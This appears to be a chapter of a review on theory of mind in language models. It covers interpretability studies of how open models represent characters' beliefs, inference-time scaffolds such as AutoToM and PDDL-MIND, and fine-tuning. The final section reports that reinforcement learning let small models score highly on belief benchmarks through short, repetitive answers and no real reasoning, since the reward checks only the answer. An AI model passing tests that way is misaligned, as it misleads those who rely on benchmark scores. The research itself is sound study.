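The tests so far judge a model by what it writes or does. When developers publish a model's parameters, researchers can also record and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can then investigate whether a model that correctly answers "the basket" represents Sally's belief internally, and whether it uses that representation to produce the answer.

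### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every list. Researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream:

new total = old total + what the attention heads add + what the rest of the layer adds

Each layer adds to the total rather than replacing it, so a much later layer can still use what an early one added. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the total at the final token of the text.

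Attention heads move information from one token to another. At each token, a head computes a query, which is roughly a description of what to look for. It compares the query with each earlier token's key, which describes what can be found there. The better the match, the more the head copies from that token. In "Anne hid the marble because she", for example, a head at "she" might find a match at "Anne" and copy information about her. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024 that several of these studies use, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

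Information can only move forwards through the text. If the question comes after the story, it can't affect how the model processes the story, so the model has to store information where it can be retrieved at later tokens.

### Reading a belief and changing it

The simplest way to look for a belief inside a model is with a linear probe. This is a formula that multiplies each number in an internal state by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a fact, such as whether a character holds a certain belief. Researchers fit the weights on stories where they know the answer, then test the probe on new stories.

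Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a character's beliefs can be decoded from the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded every head's output at the last token. They fitted two probes to each head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other whether Noor would think it was. The truth probe worked on many heads. The belief probe failed on most, but it was right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found similar information in models that take video as input, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence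 that this information becomes more reliable with model size and instruction tuning.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. People can tell a banknote's value by its colour, but a vending machine may go by size, so repainting the note would make no difference to the machine. To find out what a model uses, we have to change the information inside it and see whether its answers change.

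Zhu and colleagues did this too, by pushing the heads' outputs in a chosen direction while the model answered. Pushing in the direction that their probe associated with Noor believing the statement had almost no effect. Pushing in a direction for the combination "Noor believes this and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy from 33% to 66% on stories in which Noor missed the swap, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on stories in which she saw it. Random directions changed little. The same method raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, since the share of stories the model got right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%.

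Activation patching is a more precise intervention. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy an internal state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the model finish. If the answer changes in the way they predicted, the copied state carried information that the model uses. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls this a foundational technique for working out how language models compute their answers.

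### How a model looks up what Bob believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses patching to trace an answer from beginning to end. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, characters know only about what they do or can observe, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". The model then has to identify what Bob believes the bottle contains.

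The researchers propose that the model answers by a method they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins a number to a coat and gives its owner a ticket with the same number. The ticket doesn't describe the coat, but matching the numbers is enough to find it. In the model, an attention head does the matching. The steps are:

1. **Ordering labels.** The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
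2. **Binding.** It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", next to the label for the beer itself. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. **Finding the right label.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model brings "first character, first container" to the final token. These labels match the ones stored at "beer", and a head brings back the label "first drink".
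4. **Fetching the answer.** The label "first drink" leads back to the token "beer", and this time a head brings back the word.

The best evidence for this account comes from a swap that produces an answer wrong for both stories. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is coffee. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the state of the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this in a late layer, the model answered "tea", so the state already contained the word. When they did it in an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", because at that point the state contained only "first drink".

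Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories and repeated the swap at every layer. The table lists the layers where the swap had the predicted effect in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

| Where the researchers changed the state | What it seems to carry | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Names of characters and containers | Their ordering labels | 20–34 |
| Drinks | Labels for the character, container and drink | 33–38 |
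| Final token | Label of the right drink | 34–52 |
| Final token | The drink itself | After 56 |

The first row involved an extra step. When the researchers changed only the labels at the names, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the numbers on the coats and the number on the ticket both changed and still matched. The answer changed only when they also kept the states at the drinks unchanged.

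The model needs a further step if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. He then knows what is in her cup, and the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that label to look back at the sentence. The researchers copied internal states from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Copying the state of the sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying the states of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone but the two together did, as expected if the label and its copy must match. The researchers don't know exactly what this lookback retrieves, but their best guess is the ordering label of the character being observed, which would lead the model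 to Carla's drink.

The same steps appeared in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and in Qwen2.5-14B. However, these three models were the only ones of 15 that got over 80% right both with and without the sentences about seeing, and the experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly. The account therefore describes only how successful models reach correct answers.

It also covers less of theory of mind than the word "believe" in the questions suggests. Characters in the restaurant stories have true beliefs or none, never false ones. The four steps would work just as well for the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The step about seeing is closer to theory of mind, because it turns what Bob can observe into what he knows, but it is also the less robust part. With three characters instead of two, all three models could still answer correctly when nobody saw anyone else,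 but none could do so consistently when some characters saw others.

Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same steps in BigToM stories, which include false beliefs. The final token again carried a label first (layers 33 to 51) and the word later (after layer 59). But the model stored the labels in different parts of the residual stream than in the restaurant stories, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

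### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues looked at real false beliefs and asked whether the parts of a model that handle them are reserved for minds. People seem to have such parts, since one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B three kinds of task with the same structure:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
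- **Photograph.** Somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes. What is in `b` after a change to `a`?

Each task also has a version in which nothing is out of date. Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives afterwards, or the program uses `b = a`, which only gives the same list a second name.

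Swapping between the two versions of Alice's story would normally change both whether her belief is out of date and what the answer is. The researchers separated these by changing the places. In one story, the truck goes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses the move. In the other, it goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it. The answer is Elm Avenue both times, but Alice's belief is out of date only in the first story. If a head carries the information that her belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should shift the model towards answering Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the second story. Copying the output of a head that carries only the answer should have no such effect.

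Researchers swapped the outputs of all 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, at the final token. The heads that signalled an out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The researchers then used pairs of stories that combined both changes. Across the heads, the effects of the combined change correlated at 0.81 with those of the first change alone, 0.72 with those of the second alone, and 0.98 with the sum of the two. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, gave nearly the same result (0.99). This is good evidence that the model solves the task in two parts, by detecting that something is out of date and then looking up the corresponding answer.

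The first part is not specific to beliefs. The table compares which heads signal that something is out of date in each pair of tasks, and how strongly. (The researchers set negative effects to zero here, which makes little difference.)

| Tasks compared | Correlation between the heads' effects |
|---|---|
| Belief and code | 0.90 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 |

Similar patterns could still involve different signals, so the researchers took the "out of date" direction from one task and applied it to 22 of these heads in another. On belief questions, the direction from photographs moved the model's preference 111% as much as the direction from beliefs did, and the direction from code moved it 75% as much. The belief direction transferred less well to code questions, where it had only 36% of the code direction's effect. The tasks therefore share a signal, but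 the model doesn't handle it in exactly the same way in each.

In the stories, the out-of-date answer is always the first place mentioned, so the signal might simply have meant "choose the first one". Sahin and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of this explanation by showing that the swaps still had their effect in Python programs where the correct answer was at the same position whether or not the list was a copy.

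It is less clear how the signal changes the answer. The researchers expected it to direct the later heads' attention. When they reversed the signal just before those heads, the heads' attention did move from one place to the other. But in false-belief stories, the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. In true-belief stories, it fell from 93% to 64%, while a random change of the same size lowered it only to 86%. Restoring the later heads' original queries, which help determine where they attend, undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories. So only part of the signal's effect passes through these heads.

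Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal may work with the lookbacks. The signal would determine whether the model needs the old place or the new one, and a lookback would then fetch the word. Nobody has yet tested both mechanisms in the same stories.

### Choosing between belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked how a model keeps what a character believes separate from what is true. Their texts are simple. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red. The model has to complete a sentence about either what Anna believes or the cup's real colour. The main experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

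The researchers found a small part of the model's state that controlled which colour it gave for Anna's belief. They call it a value slot. The same slot also controlled the colour the model gave for reality, at 87% to 95% of full strength, so it holds a colour without determining whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is real.

The choice between Anna's belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in a part of the state that the researchers call a router. To show this, they took the router's state from a text about somebody's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. They copied it into an unfinished sentence about the cup that the model would otherwise have completed with "red". The model answered "blue" every time and never "green", so the copied state carried the instruction to answer from the belief but did not carry a colour. A separate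 router for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router worked well in place of the other. Deleting the belief router in OLMo-2-7B during ordinary use reduced the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, so the router is not just an artefact of the search.

This study also gives the clearest example of why probes are not enough. In one Qwen model, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the swaps showed that the slot the model reads the colour from does not separate belief from reality. A researcher with only the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model separates them at the colour word.

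The model may also have to infer Anna's belief, as when she sees Ben paint the cup blue but misses a later coat of red. In the models without instruction tuning, a slot found using stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones at 74% or more of full strength, and the reverse held too. Only the inferred beliefs depended on what Anna saw. When the researchers changed which painter she was watching, the answer changed to match in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the lookback account, in which the model works out the belief from what the character could see and then stores it the same way as a stated belief.

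The evidence has some gaps. Adding the belief router's state to a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer in the Qwen models. Most of the texts were about colours and came from a few templates.

### Belief heads in Pythia

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs this kind of research itself. The system studied Pythia, a family of small models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In a typical test item, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is really in New Jersey. The model has to say either where James believes the final is or where it really is.

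In Pythia-1B, switching off one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%. Neither change much harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The model learned to report James's belief early in training and to retain the facts later, and the corresponding heads became more important as each ability grew.

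Wang and colleagues call these belief heads, but the first may only copy a place name from the prompt. The prompt includes Los Angeles but not New Jersey, so a model can answer the question about James by copying the place it has just read. When the three fact heads were off, accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%, as we would expect from a model that only copies. Steele and colleagues guard against this by putting both colours in the text in random order. In their tests, a model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about what one character thinks another believes with 94% accuracy when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

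Other results also suggest that Pythia has little ability to infer beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and the OLMo 2 family on false-belief stories. All of them did best when the character had the same information as the reader. Pythia 12B was about as accurate as the best OLMo model on true beliefs but not on false ones. Finding a head that a model needs to report a stated belief is therefore not evidence that the model can infer an unstated one.

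### Does shared machinery count against theory of mind?

These findings make it unlikely that Qwen2.5-14B was just reciting the Sally-Anne story, because heads used only to recall such stories would not be expected to respond to a copied Python list. They are also evidence against the model handling false beliefs entirely with a module dedicated to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues conclude that it combines general-purpose parts.

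Whether this counts against theory of mind depends partly on what the term should require, which is disputed, but using general-purpose parts is only weak evidence against it. A person who realises that Alice will go to Elm Avenue also uses ordinary memory of where the truck was. Beliefs and photographs can both be out of date, and any system that understands false beliefs has to be able to detect this. It matters more whether the model also handles the differences between them. Alice can learn that the truck has moved if she drives past again or a friend phones her, whereas a photograph doesn't change. Her belief can also combine with a desire to guide what she does, as when she goes looking for the truck because she wants tacos.

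The experiments with photographs and code leave out most of these differences. Each story has one move and one character whose belief matters, and no belief changes more than once. The swaps were also limited to the final token, and by then the model may already have worked out from earlier parts of the story that Alice missed the move. That step needs different evidence in each task: what Alice could see, when the photographer arrived, or whether the program made a copy. Any computation specific to beliefs could well happen in that step, where the method would have missed it. Sahin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out belief-specific circuits and their results don't establish whether the models mentalize.

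The other studies offer two candidates for a more specific mechanism. One is the lookback that uses who can see whom, though nobody has yet compared it with what a model does on a matching task about cameras or computer programs. The other is the belief router, which seems less specific than its name suggests, because Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that a shared router also handles fiction, past times and hypothetical situations.

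A harder test would have Alice and Bob leave at different times, so that each has a different false belief about where the truck is. A signal that only meant "out of date" would not be enough, because the model would also have to track who holds each belief and which earlier place that person has in mind. Sahin and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, with three or more possible answers. These experiments would also help show whether the signal directs the later heads to a place or just makes the older of two answers more likely.

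Nested beliefs raise the same problem. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) have begun to study them in newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They wrote questions in which each level of belief depends on a different event. Only three of the 120 fourth-order questions they checked in the Hi-ToM benchmark met this condition. Their interventions link a common type of mistake to the use of evidence for a shallower belief. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, a model may use the event that settled where Amy thinks it is. GPT-4's answers on Hi-ToM in 2023 had suggested the same kind of mistake, but nobody could look inside that model to confirm the cause.

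The questions from You et al. are also hard for the strongest models. Without special prompting, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of first-order questions correctly but only 32.5% of fourth-order ones. People who could not reread the stories answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

Outside researchers can't patch GPT-6 Sol's activations because OpenAI has not released its parameters. Most of what they know about how models pass theory-of-mind tests comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. A reasoning model may be able to pass with simpler mechanisms, because once it has written "Alice left before the truck moved", it can attend to that sentence instead of reconstructing from the story what she saw.

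## Adding structure when the model answers

A sentence such as "Alice left before the truck moved" might also help a model if it comes from outside the model. Many systems provide this kind of help while the model answers, usually without changing its parameters. Some cut the story down to what one character knows. Others calculate which beliefs and desires would explain the character's actions, or use an ordinary computer program to track events.

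The BigToM story about Noor the barista shows how they differ. In the full version, Noor fills a pitcher with the oat milk a customer asked for, and her coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy with something else. She then makes the customer's cappuccino from the pitcher. The test question is which milk she believes is in the pitcher.

### Leaving out what a character missed

SimToM prompts the model twice. The model first picks out the events Noor knows about, which should exclude the swap. It then answers from the shortened story, in which the pitcher has only ever held oat milk. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that models could almost solve ToMi and BigToM with perfect filtering. But filtering requires judging who witnessed what, and models are worse at that than people.

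Filtering also helps little when the story doesn't reveal what a character noticed. Some BigToM questions leave this out on purpose, so the model has to infer the belief from what the character does next. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on these questions, it got 63.5% right when the character's belief was true and 62% when it was false. With SimToM, it got 25% and 75%. Those SimToM scores would result if the model answered three times out of four as if the character had missed the change, whatever she did afterwards.

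SymbolicToM keeps a graph of beliefs for each character. Noor's graph links the pitcher to oat milk, and the coworker's links it to almond milk. Further graphs hold what each thinks the other believes. When a question mentions Noor, the system retrieves the relevant sentences from her graph and gives the model only those. The number of graphs grows exponentially with the order of the question. Five characters need five graphs for first-order beliefs, 20 for second-order and 320 for fourth-order. Chen and colleagues add that a graph may lose earlier beliefs, so the system might not be able to list every place a character once thought an object was.

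### Using the model's probabilities

Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Normally a researcher has to list the possible beliefs and desires and specify how probable each action is under each of them, but a language model can do both. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, using a scenario much like the food trucks. A person passes up an open Chinese restaurant, finds that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to eat at the Chinese one, although a Mexican one is also open. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

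GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, each with a starting probability of 5%. When it estimated only how likely each move was under each hypothesis, applying Bayes' rule to those estimates gave the best hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. That probability was 11.9% when GPT-4o did all the steps in one answer, and 1.2% when it simply stated its conclusion. GPT-4o could estimate the likelihood of individual moves fairly well but was bad at combining the estimates.

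Several systems apply the same idea to benchmarks. BIP-ALM translates the scene into symbols, takes its hypotheses from the answer options, and uses a language model fine-tuned to estimate how likely the actions are, so it isn't strictly a method for unchanged models. LIMP does much the same in ordinary language and handles two people, one of whom may be helping or hindering the other. Thought Tracing, from Kim, Sclar and colleagues' *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, generates several hypotheses about a character's state of mind and adjusts their weights to fit what it observes.

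In BIP-ALM and LIMP, researchers decide in advance which mental states matter. AutoToM makes that choice itself:

1. The language model extracts the situation, actions and remarks from the story and puts them in order.
2. It proposes the simplest model of the character that could answer the question, using only the last moment of the story.
3. It suggests possible values for each hidden mental state, discards unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities that link them. Ordinary arithmetic then combines these into a probability for each answer.
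4. The system measures how uncertain the result is. If it is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state, such as a goal, or else an earlier moment of the story, and repeats the inference.

The score that decides when to stop is:

U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. n is the number of mental variables in the model, so adding a variable raises U only if it lowers H enough to offset the increase in n. AutoToM stops once U is above −0.693.

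In Noor's case, the system begins with her belief and her last action. Without a goal, she is equally likely to use the pitcher whichever milk she thinks it holds, so each answer gets 50% and U is too low. The system then adds her goal of making a good cappuccino for a customer who wants oat milk. She is now much more likely to use the pitcher if she thinks it holds oat milk, so the probability of that answer rises to 90%. H falls to 0.33, and the loop ends.

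With two options and two variables, AutoToM accepts an answer as soon as its probability reaches about 64%. This low threshold saves computation, but a slightly wrong estimate could make AutoToM accept an answer too early.

The table shows how these methods did in tests by Zhang and colleagues, all using GPT-4o. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
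|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| SimToM | 79.9 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 |
| SymbolicToM | 98.6 | – | – | – | 44.5 |
| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 |

SymbolicToM and LIMP did well on the benchmarks they were designed for, but did worse than GPT-4o alone on Hi-ToM. AutoToM was the only method to improve on GPT-4o on every benchmark. In the original food-truck scenes, its answers correlated with human judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs. The model that Baker and colleagues built by hand for those scenes reached 0.91 and 0.78, and GPT-4o alone reached 0.30 and 0.04.

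AutoToM's results depend heavily on the language model that supplies its estimates. When Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran it with two open 8-billion-parameter models in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, its score on MMToM-QA fell from 83.0% to 65.0% with Qwen3-VL and 62.7% with InternVL3.5. AutoToM still improved both models' scores on that benchmark, but it lowered them on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM. On Hi-ToM, Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% alone and 39.0% with AutoToM, which used 225,000 tokens per question, compared with 12,000 when GPT-4o supplied the estimates. Bayes' rule can't correct bad estimates, and AutoToM probably used more tokens because it keeps looping while the model is uncertain. Liao and colleagues were comparing AutoToM with their own system, but they gave both the same input.

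### Giving the record-keeping to a program

A wrong answer about Noor could mean the model misread the story, lost track of the milk, or reasoned badly about her belief. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built PDDL-MIND to separate these causes. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for describing actions so that a program can execute them.

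The researchers wrote a short file of rules for actions such as moving, opening a container, picking something up and telling somebody something. Each rule states when the action is possible and what it changes. For example, a person can open a cabinet only if they are in the same place as the cabinet, and afterwards they have seen everything inside it. The system works in four steps, three of which use the language model:

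1. The model translates the opening situation into PDDL, including where everyone and everything is.
2. It translates the events into a list of actions.
3. A program executes the actions in order, ignores any that the rules do not allow, and records the results, including what each person has seen and heard.
4. The model reads this record and answers the question.

By the end of Noor's story, the record should show that the pitcher contains almond milk but that Noor has seen only oat milk in it. The model then has to infer that she will act on what she saw.

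Yi and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. One gave the model the translated actions but not the program's record, and the other made the model write its own rules. The table gives GPT-4o's scores.

| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Story only, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| PDDL-MIND with rules written by the model | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Translated actions without the record | 77.4 | 79.6 |
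| Full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Translation alone added 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMA-ToM. The program's record added another 11 points on MMToM-QA and 9 on MuMA-ToM. Having a program keep the record seems to matter, because a different method, in which the language model describes each new state itself, scored only 36.0% on MMToM-QA with GPT-4o.

The starting scores are less certain than the final ones. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-4o alone at 44.0% on MMToM-QA and 63.6% on MuMA-ToM, whereas the other group found that it did much better on MMToM-QA. Differences in prompts and samples may explain this. With a starting score of 63.6% on MuMA-ToM, translation would add 16 points there instead of 38, which is still more than the record adds.

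### Was tracking the problem?

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they parse text and track state unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. Tracking accounts for the smaller part of this, since most of the improvement came from translation. The scores for each type of question raise a further doubt about the conclusion. On MMToM-QA, full PDDL-MIND raised GPT-4o's score from 85.3% to only 91.0% on questions about beliefs, but from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on beliefs and rose by 37.5 points on goals.

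Newer models show the same imbalance. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without any help scored 98.0% on beliefs and 49.7% on goals, where guessing would give 50%. The model has little trouble recording what the person saw but struggles to work out from her behaviour what she wants. The program's record probably helps because it lists what she has seen after each action, which makes it easier to notice that she left something behind.

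Even with a correct record, GPT-4o sometimes inferred the wrong goal. In one case, Karen opens the fridge and closes it, then opens the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, and closes that too. The question is whether she wants chips or a remote control. GPT-4o chose the chips, although its reasoning mentioned that she had seen them and not taken them. Inverse planning would infer that she doesn't want the chips, because if she did, she would have had no reason to close the microwave without taking them. GPT-4o's answer is still understandable, since few people look for a remote control in a microwave.

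Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the full system's errors on the two benchmarks. They attributed 13 to a wrong or incomplete record and 27 to reasoning about beliefs or about what somebody would otherwise have done. In one of the 13, the model had classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program rejected the action of opening it. The final answer then relied on an almost empty record.

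The system gets about 12% of questions wrong. From this, the researchers estimate that it would still get about 8% wrong through reasoning errors if the record were always right. That is about two-thirds of the current errors, even though the program already does part of the reasoning.

Whether the program is doing part of the reasoning depends on where we draw the line between tracking and theory of mind. The rule that people who open a cabinet have seen what is in it does more than record where objects are, because it infers what somebody knows from what they could see. GPT-4 usually failed at this step in the stories about transparent containers. The record includes both where things were and who had seen them, so when the full system does better than the version without a record, we can't tell which information the model needed.

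An experiment by Liao and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. Their system, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record for each character and uses it to adjust the probabilities in an inverse-planning model. They took 50 Hi-ToM scenarios in which an object moves to one of two new places and a character either sees the move or misses it. They asked where the object was and where the character thought it was.

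GPT-4o alone answered every question about the object's real location correctly, but only 57% of those about the character's belief. AutoToM did no better on beliefs, at 57.5%, while PIP-ToM reached 98.5%. Without its separate records, PIP-ToM still got every location right, but its accuracy on belief questions where the character had missed a move fell from 99% to 22%. All 78 wrong answers gave the object's real location. GPT-4o could follow the object in these stories but could not reliably keep its position separate from what the character knew.

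The fall to 22% overstates the difficulty for an ordinary model, because without separate records PIP-ToM favours answers that match the full story. The comparison between 100% and 57% for GPT-4o alone is fairer. PIP-ToM also relies partly on labels in its input to work out who witnessed what.

A good record is more often enough to answer questions about beliefs than questions about goals. Liao and colleagues answered questions directly from the records, without inverse planning, wherever the records allowed it. On MMToM-QA, this method correctly answered all 290 of the belief questions it covered, but only 66% of the 185 goal questions. Inverse planning raised accuracy on the same goal questions to 88%.

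I therefore accept only part of Yi and colleagues' diagnosis. I agree that models lose many points because they do not reliably extract and organise the events of a story. But the program also supplies inferences about what people know, and the benchmarks also test whether a model can infer what people want. Giving the model a record of where everything is, but not of what each person has seen and heard, would show how much of the program's benefit comes from tracking locations.

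Comparisons with human scores also need care. Yi and colleagues report human accuracy on MMToM-QA as 82.5%, below their system's 88.3%, but Liao and colleagues report it as 93.0%. On FANToM, Yi and colleagues compare PDDL-MIND's 80.0% with a human score of 87.5%, and describe both as averages over single questions. The FANToM paper, however, reported 87.5% as the share of question sets that people got entirely right, which is a much harder test.

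### Speed, scope and hand-written rules

SimToM needs two calls to the language model. PDDL-MIND needs three, plus a program that takes almost no computing power. An earlier version of AutoToM averaged about 30 calls per question. The extra work can be worthwhile. In a simulated household, a helper sped up a person's tasks by 27.7% when it used AutoToM to infer their goal, compared with 6.8% when it used GPT-4o alone. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, left AutoToM and Thought Tracing out of their tests of such helpers because both were too slow to respond in real time.

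PDDL-MIND needs little compute partly because researchers wrote its rules in advance. A version that generated its own rules scored 13 points lower on MMToM-QA and 10 points lower on MuMA-ToM. The researchers excluded the examples they had used to design the rules from the test, but they built the rules around the kinds of events in current benchmarks, and they warn that the gains may partly reflect this fit.

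The program could fail predictably on stories outside that range. Under the published rules, people see what is in a container when they open it, but no rule covers transparent containers. If Sam looked at a see-through bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the record would not show that she had seen the popcorn, and the program would repeat GPT-3.5's mistake. The rules also don't cover watching someone else move an object. If Noor stood beside her coworker during the swap, or Sally looked through the keyhole, the model would have to infer what they had seen without a rule. A researcher could add rules for these cases, but would have to anticipate them first.

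AutoToM relies less on rules like these because the language model judges what a character would notice and do. It can therefore handle a story about a see-through bag without new code, but it may judge the story wrongly. The only mental states it can add are observations, beliefs, goals and beliefs about other people's minds, so it cannot directly represent the hurt feelings in a faux pas story. PIP-ToM, which combines inverse planning with separate records, did better than AutoToM on all three benchmarks that Liao and colleagues used, scoring 84.2% on MMToM-QA even with the small Qwen3-VL. However, it needs more hand-written structure, and its creators expect that new kinds of mental state may need new rules.

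## Training models to reason about minds

If a model learned to track what each character knows, it would not need hand-written rules or repeated calls for each question. Researchers have tried to teach this skill through further training, mostly with small open models and often on benchmarks that others use as tests.

### Two ways to train on one story

In one Hi-ToM story, the pear is in the blue suitcase when Charlotte leaves, and Aiden and Isabella move it only afterwards. The question is where Charlotte thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is, and the answer is the blue suitcase.

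Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the story, the question and the answer, "blue suitcase", and adjusts its parameters to make that answer more probable. The examples usually contain no reasoning, so the model learns to answer immediately.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, each with a reasoning trace and an answer, and a short program checks the answers. Lu and colleagues used 16 attempts per question in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). A right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 2. An attempt also gains a point if it keeps the reasoning separate from the answer in the required format, and loses a point if it doesn't. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. Those four score 3, the other twelve score −1, and the average is 0. Training makes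 the attempts that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If all 16 score the same, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

One of the four successful traces might explain that Aiden and Isabella were still in the room when Charlotte left, so she has no reason to think either of them believes anything different. Another might only note where the pear was when Charlotte left. A third might confuse Aiden with another character and reach the right answer by luck. All three earn 3 points, because the program checks the answer and the format but not the reasoning.

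### High scores that did not transfer

Lu and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3,200 training questions came from ExploreToM and Hi-ToM's story generator, and the Hi-ToM questions went up to third order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest model and a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts long texts.

| Model | Fourth-order Hi-ToM | ToMi | ExploreToM in natural prose |
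|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 46.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.5B, before training | 23.8 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 54.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.5B, supervised | 88.2 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| 7B, before training | 17.8 | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 94.5 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| 7B, supervised | 93.7 | 81.1 | 75.6 |

A model with half a billion parameters beats GPT-4o by 40 points on fourth-order beliefs, which is suspicious, and the reasoning traces add to the doubt. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or parts of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and conclude that a model may not need to reason explicitly about minds to do well on these benchmarks.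 Supervised training reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

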